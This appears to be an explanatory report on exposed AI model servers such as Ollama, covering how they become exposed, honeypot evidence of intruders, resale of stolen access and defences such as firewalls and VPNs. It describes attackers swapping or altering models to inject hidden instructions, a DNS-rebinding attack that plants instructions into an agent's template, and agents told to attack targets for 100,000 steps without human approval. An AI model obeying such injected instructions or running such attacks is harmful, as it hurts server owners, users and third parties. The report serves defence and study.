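# Responses to exposed AI model servers: hardening, monitoring, notification and disruption

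## What an exposed model server is

A model server is a program that loads an AI model into a computer's memory and answers requests for the model's output over a network. OpenAI, Google and other large companies run model servers in their own data centres and sell access to them. Many smaller organisations and individuals now run their own, partly to keep their data on their own machines and save money. They use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

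An exposed server is one of these machines that accepts connections from every address on the internet. If it also answers without a login, it is an open server. Intruders find open servers and use their models at the owner's expense. With Ollama, the most widespread of these programs, they can also delete the model.

### From request to reply

Suppose a small company has installed a model on an office computer, and an employee uses a chat program to query it. The chat program, called the client, sends a message to the office computer's network address over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The message contains the name of a model, the employee's text and a route, which is an address within the server's programming interface. Ollama's route for conversations is `/api/chat`.

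*Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides the rest of the message's path into layers. A serving program receives the message and forwards it to an inference engine, which runs the trained model to produce a reply. The reply returns by the same route. The engine generates it in short fragments of text called tokens, and by default Ollama sends each one as soon as it is ready. The last fragment includes token counts and timings. In an example from Ollama's documentation, a prompt of 11 tokens and a reply of 18 took 0.17 seconds, more than half of it spent loading the model.

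Nothing in this exchange requires the server to know who sent the message. A login is an extra step that somebody has to add.

Four programs come up again and again in the literature on exposure, and they do different jobs.

- **Ollama** downloads models, stores them, loads them when a request arrives and serves the output. Its appeal is convenience: one installation, one command per model.
- **vLLM** is an inference engine with a server attached, built to handle many simultaneous users on powerful graphics processors (GPUs).
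- **llama.cpp** is an engine written in C and C++ that runs compressed models on modest hardware, including machines with no GPU. It has a small server of its own, and Ollama began as a layer on top of it.
- **LiteLLM** runs no model. It is a gateway that forwards requests to other model servers or to paid services such as OpenAI's, using keys that the owner has stored in it. A stranger who gets through an open LiteLLM gateway is spending the owner's money with those services.

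All four accept requests in the format that OpenAI devised for its own service. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* shows the official OpenAI client working with a private machine once the user changes the address and key. This is convenient for owners and equally so for intruders, who need no special software to use someone else's server.

Hou and colleagues used an internet-wide search engine in April 2025 and found 155,423 Ollama services, compared with 6,077 for vLLM and 4,234 for llama.cpp. Because Ollama dominates the counts, most measurements of exposure are about Ollama.

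### How one setting opens the server

An IP address identifies a machine on a network, and a port is a number that identifies one program on that machine. The bind address is the network address on which a program accepts connections. Ollama uses port 11434 and gives its default bind address as 127.0.0.1, which accepts connections only from the same machine.

To reach the model from a laptop, the owner usually changes a setting named `OLLAMA_HOST` to 0.0.0.0, which makes the server listen on every IPv4 network the machine is on. The owner is probably thinking of the office network, but whether the rest of the internet can also reach the server depends on where the machine is connected.

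A rented cloud machine commonly has a public IP address, so changing the bind address opens the server to the whole internet unless a firewall blocks access. A computer at home or in an office usually has a private address, often one beginning with 10 or 192.168, which outsiders cannot reach directly. To expose a server on such a computer, somebody must also take a second step, such as setting the router to forward port 11434 to it. Because outsiders cannot reach private addresses directly, Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, a rule for detecting outside connections to Ollama, exempts those private ranges. A server can also be exposed without changing the bind address. Ollama's documentation explains how to connect it to tunnelling services such as ngrok, which give a program on 127.0.0.1 an address on the public internet.

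According to Ollama's documentation, an ordinary installation is not publicly accessible by default, contrary to what Hou and colleagues write, but its local interface requires no authentication. Owners can easily miss the lack of authentication because many client programs require an API key, a password for software, before they will connect. Ollama accepts any key the client sends without checking it, so an owner who has entered one may well believe that it protects something.

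### What a stranger can do

Ollama's routes fall into three groups, and on an open server all of them answer to anybody.

| Group | Main routes | What a stranger can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading information | `/api/tags`, `/api/show`, `/api/ps`, `/api/version` | List the installed and loaded models, read their settings, learn the software version |
| Running the model | `/api/generate`, `/api/chat`, `/api/embed`, `/v1/chat/completions` | Obtain text, code or other output at the owner's expense |
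| Managing models | `/api/pull`, `/api/create`, `/api/copy`, `/api/push`, `/api/delete` | Put new models on the machine, alter what is there, remove it |

Even the read-only routes can help an intruder, who can use the version number to find known flaws that the owner has not yet patched. The model details can include the system prompt, the owner's standing instructions to the model, which sometimes describes the owner's business.

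With the second group, the stranger uses electricity and computing time, and the owner may notice only that everything has become slow. By default, Ollama works on one request per model at a time and queues up to 512 more, so the owner's next request has to wait behind a stranger's long job.

The routes for managing models get less attention than they deserve. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack reports that it deleted a model from its own server without needing credentials. A stranger can also fill the disk with downloads, or create a model with a system prompt of their choosing. If an application then uses the altered model, its users get answers shaped by an outsider, with no sign of this on the screen.

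vLLM's interface is different. The owner picks the model when starting the program, and can require a key. But vLLM's *Security* lists a good number of routes that the key does not cover, among them one that runs the model and one that pauses it for everyone.

### The SentinelLABS and Censys survey

*Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, gives the fullest picture of exposed Ollama servers over time. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and its partner Censys, a commercial internet-scanning company, recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 distinct hosts (machines on which a scan found Ollama) in 130 countries. Other surveys' totals range from about 25,000 Ollama servers to 320,102 services of all kinds.

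The average of 41 observations per host is misleading because some hosts appeared far more often than others. About 36% appeared exactly once and contributed less than 1% of the observations. The 13% of hosts seen more than 100 times, about 23,000 machines, accounted for nearly 76% of the observations, or roughly 240 each, which is nearly one a day. These persistent hosts matter most to intruders, who want machines that stay online, and they are also up long enough for a warning to reach their operators. The single sightings are harder to interpret. Some were surely brief experiments, but home connections change their IP addresses from time to time, and a scan that identifies hosts by address would count one such machine several times.

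The share of hosts on each type of network depends on how they are classified. SentinelLABS first classified them by type of network operator and found 56% on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. In a second classification, by broader tiers, very large cloud companies accounted for 32% and telecom and residential networks for another 32%, with smaller hosting firms among the remainder. Between 16% and 19% of the labels were empty. By either method, many exposed servers are on connections where changing the bind address would not normally have been enough to expose them, so port forwarding must be common.

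Machines at small hosting firms stayed online for long stretches and were more often running a model when scanned. Home machines had more models installed but ran them less. Insecurestack's smaller study also found much idle capacity. Of 254 servers it sampled in the European Union in April 2026, 8 to 12% had a model in memory at any one time. Ollama by default unloads a model five minutes after its last use, so most of those servers had just been used.

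A model with tool calling can produce a structured request, for example to look up the weather or run a command, but as Ollama's documentation shows, the program that called the model carries the request out. A stranger who connects directly to a bare Ollama server would therefore be running tools on their own computer. More than 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS survey advertised tool calling. SentinelLABS rates this as the gravest risk it found, saying that such hosts can execute code and reach other systems, which overstates the risk for a bare Ollama server. The danger is real where the owner has also exposed an application that executes such requests or searches private documents, but a scan of Ollama's port cannot show how common this is. The 48% is best read as the share of hosts offering models suitable for automated work.

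The same interpretation applies to the 5,000 hosts that SentinelLABS singles out for high capability and availability. On average, they were online 87% of the time and ran 1.8 models. "Capability" here refers to features such as tool calling, which are weak evidence of how good the models are.

### How good the models are

Most of the models were small. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values adjusted during training. The most common size range in the survey was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts, followed closely by 1 to 3 billion and 4 to 7 billion. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the top three model families in every ranking.

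Memory requirements explain this pattern. Developers commonly publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes. Quantization compresses the model by storing each value less precisely, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, the same model needs about 4 gigabytes in theory and a little more in practice. On a server that Hou and colleagues examined, a compressed Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters took up 4.9 gigabytes. In the SentinelLABS survey, 4-bit formats made up 72% of all formats observed, and one of them, Q4_K_M, was present on 48% of hosts.

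An ordinary gaming computer can run a model of that size, but larger models need more memory. Ollama recommends at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory for a coding model with 30 billion parameters, which means a top consumer card, and its documentation shows a 70-billion-parameter model occupying 42 gigabytes.

By late 2026 the three leading families are old, and the best open-weight models are much larger and far more capable, especially at programming and long tasks that involve tools. Moonshot's Kimi K2 already had about a trillion parameters in 2025, more than a hundred times as many as a typical model in the survey. Such a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, but all of them have to be in memory. At 4 bits per parameter, they take up about 500 gigabytes, which requires at least seven data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Few home machines have anywhere near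 that much memory.

Some exposed servers may have stronger hardware, but the evidence is weak. Insecurestack found 17 servers with models in the MXFP4 format and 13 with models in FP8, and inferred from both formats that the servers had data-centre GPUs. The inference from MXFP4 is doubtful, because OpenAI's gpt-oss models come in that format and the smaller one runs on a consumer card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The list of popular models in the same sample is more informative. It included a model with just 135 million parameters, but also glm-4.7-flash, which was released in 2026. At least some owners therefore keep up with new models, which tend to be better than older ones of the same size.

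An intruder can use the server's management routes to download any other model the hardware can run. Ollama also sells access to large models on its own cloud machines. Once an owner has signed in, the local server authenticates requests for those models automatically, so an intruder could use the owner's account to run a model far too large for the machine itself.

### Who can act

The **owner** has the most direct control over the server, through its bind address, firewall and any login, and is often the only person who knows why it exists. The **software maker** sets the defaults for new installations and writes the patches. Its decisions and mistakes affect a very large number of machines. SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in the handling of one popular format could affect nearly half of the hosts at once.

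The **hosting company** rents out the machine, knows the customer and can cut the server off. The **internet provider** is in a similar position for a home line, since it can match an address to a subscriber. It also has a contract with that subscriber, so it can pass on a warning or restrict the connection. An outside security team has no such contract, and for such a team SentinelLABS is right that the means of enforcement available in large clouds often do not exist in homes and on small rented servers. The **state** can pay for warnings, impose duties on the other parties, and pursue intruders through the police and the courts.

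Developers of open-weight models have almost no part in responding to exposed servers. Once someone else has a copy of the model's parameters, the developer can't watch for abuse or close an account the way a company that sells access to its model can.

An exposed server also seldom reveals who runs it, which makes it harder for outsiders to help. As insecurestack points out, a rented machine in Germany running Llama 3.2 might be hosting a student's side project or processing customer data for a regulated business, and the two look the same from the outside.

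## What intruders do with open model servers

Most of what researchers know about intruders comes from honeypots, decoy servers that record what strangers do to them. A decoy has no legitimate users, so every request comes from someone who found the server by scanning the internet or heard about it from someone who did.

Several teams ran decoy model servers in 2026 and recorded broadly similar behavior. Most visitors only check what is on the server. A minority try the model out, fewer try to change it, and a handful have connected it to tools for breaking into other people's systems.

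### How a decoy model server works

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) describe Ollure, a decoy they built at the Technical University of Denmark. It imitates an Ollama server on Ollama's usual port but has no model behind it, so it is cheap to run. Intruders can't put it to harmful use because nothing on it generates text or executes commands.

The hard part is making the imitation convincing. A program that returns prepared text responds much faster than a real model, so the team timed a working Ollama installation and added matching delays. Ollure answers a simple question in two to three seconds. If the visitor asks for a model that is supposedly not in memory, Ollure waits another 52 to 54 seconds, as if loading it. A fake download of a model with 8 billion parameters takes more than eight minutes.

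The Ollure decoy comes in two versions. The simpler one gives every visitor the same fixed answers. The fuller one keeps track of each visitor until they have made no requests for half an hour, so a model they have "downloaded" then appears in the list of models. It also does sums and repeats words on demand, because early visitors mostly asked for those. The team ran both versions on a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and on a university network, four decoys in all, for 84 days until 20 September 2026.

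A decoy doesn't need powerful hardware. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, posed as a powerful AI server.

### What the decoys recorded

A larger set of 14 decoys went online a month after Ollure's run ended. They belonged to Vectoral, a company that sells fraud detection to AI providers. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports four weeks of traffic to them. The first malicious request arrived within five hours.

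| | Ollure | Vectoral |
|---|---|---|
| Software imitated | Ollama | Ollama, vLLM, LiteLLM |
| Decoys | 4 | 14 |
| Requests | 290,887 | 426,832 |
| Distinct addresses | 2,793 | 11,312 |
| Requests that only gathered information | 79.36% | 76.5% |
| Addresses that asked a model for output | at least 36% | about 6% |
| Requests to change models | 1.4% | 0.7%, including other administrative routes |

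Each Ollure decoy received about 870 requests a day on average, and each Vectoral decoy about 1,090. These averages are a poor guide to the number of intruders, because a few addresses sent most of the traffic. The median visitor to an Ollure decoy made two or three requests, while one address made 63,690.

The gap between 36% and 6% probably has more to do with who was counted than with a change in behaviour. Vectoral's total includes well over a thousand addresses that tried to exploit WordPress and other software the decoys were not running, and a similar number that looked for password files. Ollure listened only on Ollama's port, where visitors are more likely to be interested in AI.

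Even the visitors who asked for output seldom had a use for it. More than half of the 56,063 such requests to Ollure were arithmetic. Only 51 asked for computer code, and 19 asked for plainly harmful material such as drug recipes. On Vectoral's decoys, the most common question was a riddle about a farmer's sheep, with new numbers each time so that a prepared answer would fail. One client asked 6,408 times for the product of 17 and 19. Visitors can use such questions to check whether a server works, which model it actually runs, and whether it is a decoy. A visitor who suspects a decoy will probably leave, so these records may well understate how much intruders use servers that pass these checks.

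Attempts to change models were rarer and came from very few people. Ollure recorded 3,983, of which 3,832 were download requests from just 45 addresses. More than half of the download requests named a model that does not exist, which suggests that the sender was only checking whether the server allowed downloads. Another 501 asked for "abliterated" models, which have been altered so they no longer refuse harmful requests. Another 55 gave a file path on the server instead of a model name, hoping to reach passwords and access keys.

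The requests to create models were few, but their aims were clearer. In 29, the visitor tried to give a new model the name of a well-known one. Another 27 contained a message telling the model to warn users about a security flaw and ask for a Bitcoin donation. One visitor wanted a persona that would recruit students for an obscure AI research group. Others embedded code for mining cryptocurrency.

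### What a decoy cannot show

A researcher measuring exposure and a thief choosing a target can send the same request to a decoy server, so whoever reads the decoy's logs has to guess why it was sent.

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, visitors told the server to download a model from an outside address and then watched that address to see whether the server connected. GreyNoise concluded that they were probably security researchers or people hunting bugs for a reward. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* reports the same technique from decoys in spring 2026 but describes the people behind it as threat actors.

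GreyNoise was more worried by two addresses that produced 80,469 sessions in eleven days. They tried more than 70 model names with innocuous questions, such as how many states there are in the United States. GreyNoise attributed the sessions to a professional attacker compiling a list of targets, because both addresses had a long record of probing for known software flaws. That inference is sensible, but it relies on the addresses' history, and several people can use one address.

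Decoys also reveal little about real victims, because a decoy has no owner to lose money, no users to mislead and no confidential files. Traces that the security company Rapid7 found on real servers fill part of this gap, and the section on detecting unauthorised use covers them.

### Resale

Access to AI models costs money, so stolen access has a market. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security describe what the company considers the first documented business selling such access with a known operator. By their account, scanners find open servers, partly through public search engines for internet-connected machines. Two to eight hours later, on average, a machine that Pillar links to the website silver.inc tests each server by trying placeholder keys, listing the models and judging the replies. The website sells access to models from more than 30 providers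 at 40 to 60% below the usual price. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and takes PayPal and cryptocurrency.

Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 sessions over about 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in 'Operation Bizarre Bazaar'* mistakenly links all of them to the operation. Cohen and Fogel attribute the sessions to several groups in the longer version of their report and give no figure for silver.inc's share. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to files, databases and other tools. Pillar has not confirmed any link between that campaign and Bizarre Bazaar.

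Cohen and Fogel identify the operator of silver.inc only by the alias "Hecker". The site's administration page displays that name, and the site shares some technical records with another service, nexeonai.com. This is fair evidence that Hecker runs silver.inc.

The link between the shop and the testing of servers is weaker. It appears to depend largely on the testing machine's address, which is in the same block of Dutch addresses as the website. Just after Pillar published, Ullrich (2026) reported in *Scanning for exposed Anthropic Models* that another address in this block was also scanning for AI servers. That address was an exit of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, so anybody could have sent those requests. GreyNoise's data confirms that the testing happened, since the machine Pillar names was one of the two behind the 80,469 sessions, but it doesn't show who controlled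 the machine.

Nobody appears to have published a denial or rebuttal of the attribution, but it has little independent support. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), an article for the security company Sysdig, repeats the findings without new evidence. Tracing a customer's request from the shop to a hijacked server would settle the matter, but neither of Pillar's accounts does this. The section on courts and police covers legal action against resellers of AI access.

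The shop's catalogue covers 30 commercial providers, so an open LiteLLM gateway containing its owner's keys is probably more worth stealing than a home computer with a small open-weight model, which can supply very little of what those providers offer. GreyNoise likewise thought whoever was using the two addresses was looking for gateways to commercial models.

Intruders may be able to sell access to small models by passing them off as better ones. Ollure recorded 172 standing instructions that told the model to present itself as Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2, which are far more capable than the typical model on an exposed server. A dishonest reseller might send such instructions, but Elzer and colleagues do not conclude that the senders were resellers, and the senders may have had another reason.

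There is better evidence that people share access to servers they do not own. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, from August 2026, describes a decoy that somebody had added to a collection of "free" AI services. A real programming assistant then connected to the decoy and sent it the session history, output from the user's files and a list of the tools on the user's machine.

### Open servers behind attack tools

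An AI agent is a program that repeatedly queries a model for the next step and carries it out with its own tools. The agent and the model can be on different continents. Because the model server doesn't store the conversation between requests, the agent has to send its instructions, its list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far with each request. An attacker who connects an agent to a decoy server therefore sends all of this to the researchers running it.

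Zenity Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, recorded three such cases in March 2026, apparently from unrelated people. In the most serious, someone sent an Ollama decoy the instructions for Strix, an agent that searches for security weaknesses on its own, and directed it at the live website of a French auction house. Repeated commands to try again suggest that a person was directing the agent. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt. The second visitor sent descriptions of 150 attack tools but named no target. The third connected OpenAI's coding agent, with added instructions meant to stop the model from refusing requests, and sent only test messages.

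*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a program that used an open Ollama server to make the decisions at every stage of a break-in, from identifying the target's software to extracting passwords. In June, Sysdig watched its developer add stages and rewrite instructions for more than eight hours, then return two days later with the improved version. All the targets were on private practice networks. Clark leaves open whether the tool had a legitimate purpose, but points out that building it on somebody else's server was theft either way. The program also requested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which an ordinary Ollama server does not have, so the developer had evidently built it for paid services and switched to a free one.

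A decoy run by the security company Symantec received the most aggressive set of instructions that summer, as Markovic reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026). The model was to find new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, working for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The request described about 74 tools. A day later, another address sent the decoy a disguised script that would have installed mining software. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests in all, most of them the usual reconnaissance.

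These cases show that people try to run attacks this way, but none of the five operators is known to have broken into a third party's system with a borrowed model. Elzer and colleagues looked for attacks on third parties in 84 days of Ollure's traffic and found none. However, Ollure is a decoy that can only do arithmetic, so an attacker's agent would not have kept using it for long.

The danger of a successful connection depends on the model. Three of the models that Sysdig's developer requested had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and models that small are poor at long tasks in which each step depends on the last. An open gateway to a leading commercial model would be far more useful to an attacker, although the provider could notice the abuse and close the account.

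### Who bears the harm

| Who bears it | Harm | What the owner is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Running costs | A slightly higher electricity bill, or a very large invoice if the server forwards requests to a paid service |
| Owner | Lost service | Slow replies, a full disk, missing models |
| Owner | Leaked data | Usually nothing |
| Owner | Compromised machine | Constant heavy load, or nothing |
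| Owner's users | Altered models | Strange answers, if somebody reports them |
| Third parties | Attacks planned on borrowed compute | Some extra load |

The cost of stolen inference to a server's owner depends almost entirely on who supplies the model. A graphics card drawing 450 watts around the clock uses about 11 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs a few dollars in most countries, and it can't use more no matter how many strangers send it requests. Charges from a paid service have no such limit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that some passed $100,000 in a single day. Those cases mostly involved stolen cloud credentials. They are a fair guide to the risk of an open gateway to paid models, but a poor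 guide to the risk of a home computer running Ollama.

Pillar warns that intruders can also read conversation history. This risk applies to gateways and chat applications that store conversations, but mostly not to a bare Ollama server, because the client program keeps the history. Visitors to Ollure asked the model to print earlier messages, but on a real Ollama server they would have got little beyond the owner's standing instructions.

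An intruder who takes over the machine itself, usually through a software flaw (covered in the section on software makers), can do much more damage. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, analysed cryptocurrency-mining malware associated with Ollama servers. The malware hides in memory under an innocent-looking name and schedules itself to restart. Darktrace, another security company, found a real AI gateway mining cryptocurrency. Outsiders had been trying to log in through the machine's remote-administration port, but Darktrace could not confirm how the intruder got in, and quite possibly the AI software was not involved.

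**The owner's users.** Users would immediately notice a crude alteration to a model, such as the begging message on Ollure. Lenhard warns that a substitute model could be harder to spot if it answered normally most of the time but sometimes inserted harmful commands into its tool requests, which would then run on the user's computer. Several visitors tried to swap the model on Vectoral's decoys, but nobody had any reason to rely on a decoy's answers, so it is unknown how often the attack works. It requires a server that people use, and many exposed servers have no regular users apart from the owner.

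**Third parties** include the French auction house and anyone else whose systems an attacker probes using a model on someone else's server. They have no relationship with the server's owner and will most likely never learn that the server exists.

Hijacked model servers are hard to get closed in large part because the victims of an attack can't see them. The model server only returns text to the attacker's agent, and the agent contacts the victim. The victim's logs therefore contain the address of the agent, or of whatever relay the attacker is using, but no trace of the model server. Zenity compares hijacked model servers to a botnet, a collection of infected machines that attack others on command. The machines in a botnet differ in that they send the attack traffic themselves, so a victim can see their addresses and complain to the internet provider.

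The owner therefore gets no complaint, and no invoice if the model runs on their own hardware. Clark observes that such an owner would see only higher load and an open port, if they looked at all. Adding a login takes an evening's work and may break programs that connect without one. The owner bears the burden of the fix while strangers receive most of the benefit, which economists call an externality.

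Closing one server also does little for those strangers while thousands of others remain open. An attacker who loses access to one model can switch to another by changing an address in a settings file, much as Sysdig's developer switched from paid services to a free one. An owner who fears a $100,000 bill has a strong reason to lock a gateway quickly, but the owner of an idle Ollama server at home has little reason to act, so that server may stay open unless the software locks it automatically or someone with influence over the owner asks.

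## Closing the network path to the server

Closing the network path to a model server stops strangers from using it, and the simplest way to do this is free. The table lists the main measures, starting with the cheapest. The times are rough estimates for someone comfortable with a command line.

| Measure | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding to 127.0.0.1 | Connections from every other machine | Programs, tunnels and web pages on the same machine | Minutes, but no other device can use the model |
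| Firewall on the machine | Connections from addresses the owner has not approved | Ports that Docker publishes | Under an hour, then updates whenever users' addresses change |
| Firewall at the cloud provider or router | The same connections, before they reach the machine | Other machines on the same network | Under an hour, with the same upkeep |
| Private network (VPN) | Everyone without a key or an account | Stolen accounts and infected devices | An evening, plus software on every device |
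| Segmentation | Machines elsewhere in the organisation | Machines with permission to connect | A day or more, plus a rule for each new use |
| Egress filtering | Connections that the server itself opens | Replies to anyone who can already reach the server | About a day, then occasional failed downloads |

### Whether Ollama is exposed by default

An ordinary Ollama installation refuses connections from other computers on the same network until the owner changes the bind address, as the hosting company centron explains in *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026). Hou and colleagues' claim that Ollama is publicly accessible by default is therefore wrong for such installations. Changing the address takes under two minutes, according to Digital Citizen's *How to Expose Ollama to the Network on Windows*, and reversing the change is just as quick.

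The claim is much closer to the truth for people who run Ollama in Docker. Docker runs programs in containers, which are isolated packages with their own private network addresses. The command in Ollama's Docker instructions includes `-p 11434:11434`, which publishes the port by connecting port 11434 on all of the machine's IPv4 and IPv6 addresses to the same port in the container. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* warns that "publishing container ports is insecure by default".

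Running that command on a rented machine with a public address and no outside firewall therefore exposes the server to the internet, even if the user never changed `OLLAMA_HOST`. On a home computer, the same command usually exposes the server only to the home network. Containers and ordinary installations return the same responses to a scan, so the share of exposed servers that were started with the Docker command is unknown.

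### Why the firewall rule does not work

Suppose the owner of the rented machine notices the problem and adds a rule denying port 11434 to ufw, the firewall tool that comes with Ubuntu Linux. The tool accepts the rule and lists the port as closed, but the server still responds to requests from strangers.

The reason is the order in which Linux handles a packet, the unit in which data travels over a network. Packets for programs on the machine itself pass through a list of rules called INPUT. Packets that the machine is to pass on to somewhere else go through another list, called FORWARD. An ordinary ufw rule for incoming traffic goes into INPUT. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* and Virtua Cloud's *Fix Docker Bypassing UFW* describe what happens next:

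1. A stranger's packet arrives for port 11434 on the machine's public address.
2. Docker's translation rule replaces that address with the container's private one.
3. Linux now treats the packet as traffic to pass on and sends it through FORWARD, where Docker's own rules accept it.
4. The packet reaches Ollama without ever passing through INPUT, so the deny rule has no effect.

The most reliable fix is to change the binding in the Docker command to `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434`, so that only programs on the machine can connect. According to Docker, other machines on the same local network segment could still reach a port published this way in versions before 28.0.0, so the owner should also update Docker.

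If only a chat interface in another container needs the model, the owner can leave out `-p`, because containers on the same Docker network can reach each other's ports without publishing them.

An owner who needs to admit other machines can put firewall rules in DOCKER-USER, a list that Docker reserves for users' rules and processes before its own. One of Docker's examples drops packets from every outside address except one. Docker rewrites a packet's destination before these rules apply, so a rule about ports has to use the container's port number, not the published one. Ollama's documented command uses 11434 for both, but an owner who has published the server on a different port can easily write a rule that matches nothing. Switching off Docker's firewall rules is a poor alternative because it usually breaks container networking.

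A firewall at the cloud provider avoids the problem because it filters traffic before the machine receives it. Some providers block all incoming connections until the customer opens a port, but others block nothing until the customer sets up a firewall, so an owner can accidentally expose a server by moving it from one provider to another.

When Ollama is installed without Docker, ufw works as expected, although a strict rule can also block legitimate programs. NVIDIA's *Set Up Ollama* describes firewalls that block the company's own containers from reaching the model. NVIDIA's installer detects this, stops, and prints the command that lets the containers through.

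### Checking from outside

A firewall's status report can be wrong, so the owner should test the server from another network. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) suggests requesting the list of models over a phone's mobile connection. If the list comes back, the server is open, but even without a reply it may still be reachable on another port, through a tunnel or over IPv6.

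IPv6 matters most at home because it can remove the protection of private addresses. Each device can have its own public address, and then only a firewall on the router or the device keeps strangers out. *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?* (2025) reports responses from 93.8 million IPv6 addresses, of which 14.9 million were inside home networks. The scan reached eleven times as many HP printers over IPv6 as the search engine Shodan lists for the whole IPv4 internet.

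A home model server may therefore be exposed even if nobody has set up port forwarding, particularly if the owner used the Docker command, which also opens the port on IPv6. It is unclear how often this happens. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found one exposed Ollama server among 281.9 million devices, but most of those devices were routers and similar equipment, which seldom run AI models.

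### Private networks

A virtual private network (VPN) lets an owner use the model from a laptop or phone without opening the server to the public. It creates encrypted links between approved devices, which can then communicate as if they were on the same local network.

WireGuard, a widely used VPN program, identifies each device by a cryptographic key and does not reply to devices whose keys are not in its configuration. Tailscale is a commercial service built on WireGuard that distributes the keys and handles sign-in. The blog post *Remote Ollama access via Tailscale or WireGuard, no public ports* recommends either, provided that the server listens only on the intended address and the firewall enforces the same restriction. Setting `OLLAMA_HOST` to the machine's VPN address instead of 0.0.0.0 makes the server listen only on the VPN.

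The owner has to install the VPN on every device that uses the model and remove the keys of devices that are lost or belong to people who have left. Visitors and borrowed computers can't connect until somebody adds them. Someone working alone can avoid most of this with SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines. SSH can forward a port on the laptop to 127.0.0.1 on the server, so Ollama's binding doesn't have to change.

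Everyone on the VPN can use every route on a bare Ollama server, including the one that deletes models. The VPN also protects the server only as well as it checks its users. Capstone Technologies Group's *Exposed server shows how a Rhysida affiliate used an AI coding agent* describes an attacker working with the Rhysida ransomware group who used leaked passwords to get in through VPNs that didn't require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. WireGuard's keys are much harder to guess or reuse than passwords, but a thief who takes an unlocked laptop also gets the key.

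Tunnelling services such as ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel give a server a public address that is open to anyone by default. They are easy to confuse with VPNs, which admit only approved devices. The tunnel program runs on the owner's machine, connects outwards and passes each request to 127.0.0.1, so binding the server to a local address or blocking incoming connections does not stop it. The ngrok and Cloudflare examples in Ollama's documentation do not include a login.

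### How a web page can reach a local server

A server on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections from programs on the same machine, including the owner's web browser, which runs code from every site the owner visits. Browsers normally prevent a page's code from reading replies from other sites, but they identify sites by name, and whoever controls a domain name chooses which address it points to.

DNS rebinding lets an attacker's web page reach a model server on the visitor's own machine. DNS translates domain names into addresses. The attacker's domain name first points to the attacker's server, which delivers the page, and the attacker then points the same name to the visitor's machine. The browser still treats everything under that name as one site, so it lets the page send commands to the local model server and read the replies. A firewall that blocks incoming connections does not help, because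 the browser's connection starts inside it.

A server can defend itself by checking the Host header, the part of a web request that contains the name the browser is trying to reach. If that name is the attacker's domain rather than a local one, the server refuses the request. Ollama lacked this check until version 0.1.29, released in 2024. *Technical Advisory* (Doussot, 2024), written for the security company NCC Group, reported the weakness.

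The fix has a large exception, which came to light in August 2026 through NemoClaw. This NVIDIA tool runs the AI agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to protect the rest of the machine. The sandbox is a Docker container, and inside a container 127.0.0.1 refers to the container itself, so the agent could not reach an Ollama server listening on the host's 127.0.0.1. NemoClaw therefore started Ollama on 0.0.0.0, but told the user that it was using Ollama on "localhost", the usual name for 127.0.0.1.

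Ollama checks the Host header only when it listens solely on the local machine, as Itach and Luz (2026) explain in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, their report for Oasis Security. NemoClaw switched the listening address to 0.0.0.0, which turned off this defence against DNS rebinding and opened the server to every device on the local network, including guests'.

In a demonstration by Itach and Luz, one visit to a web page changed the model's template, the pattern that arranges the system prompt and the conversation into the text the model receives. The changed template added a hidden instruction to every later conversation, even though the agent sent its own system prompt. The sandbox still protected the files on the machine, but could not protect the code repositories, internal systems and cloud services that the agent had permission to use. Nobody had reported a real attack by the time Itach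 and Luz published.

NVIDIA describes the flaw, CVE-2026-65105, more narrowly. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026) covers missing authentication on Linux and assumes an attacker on a neighbouring network. Its severity score of 8.1 out of 10 reflects leaked information and interrupted service but not tampering, which was the most serious result of the demonstration.

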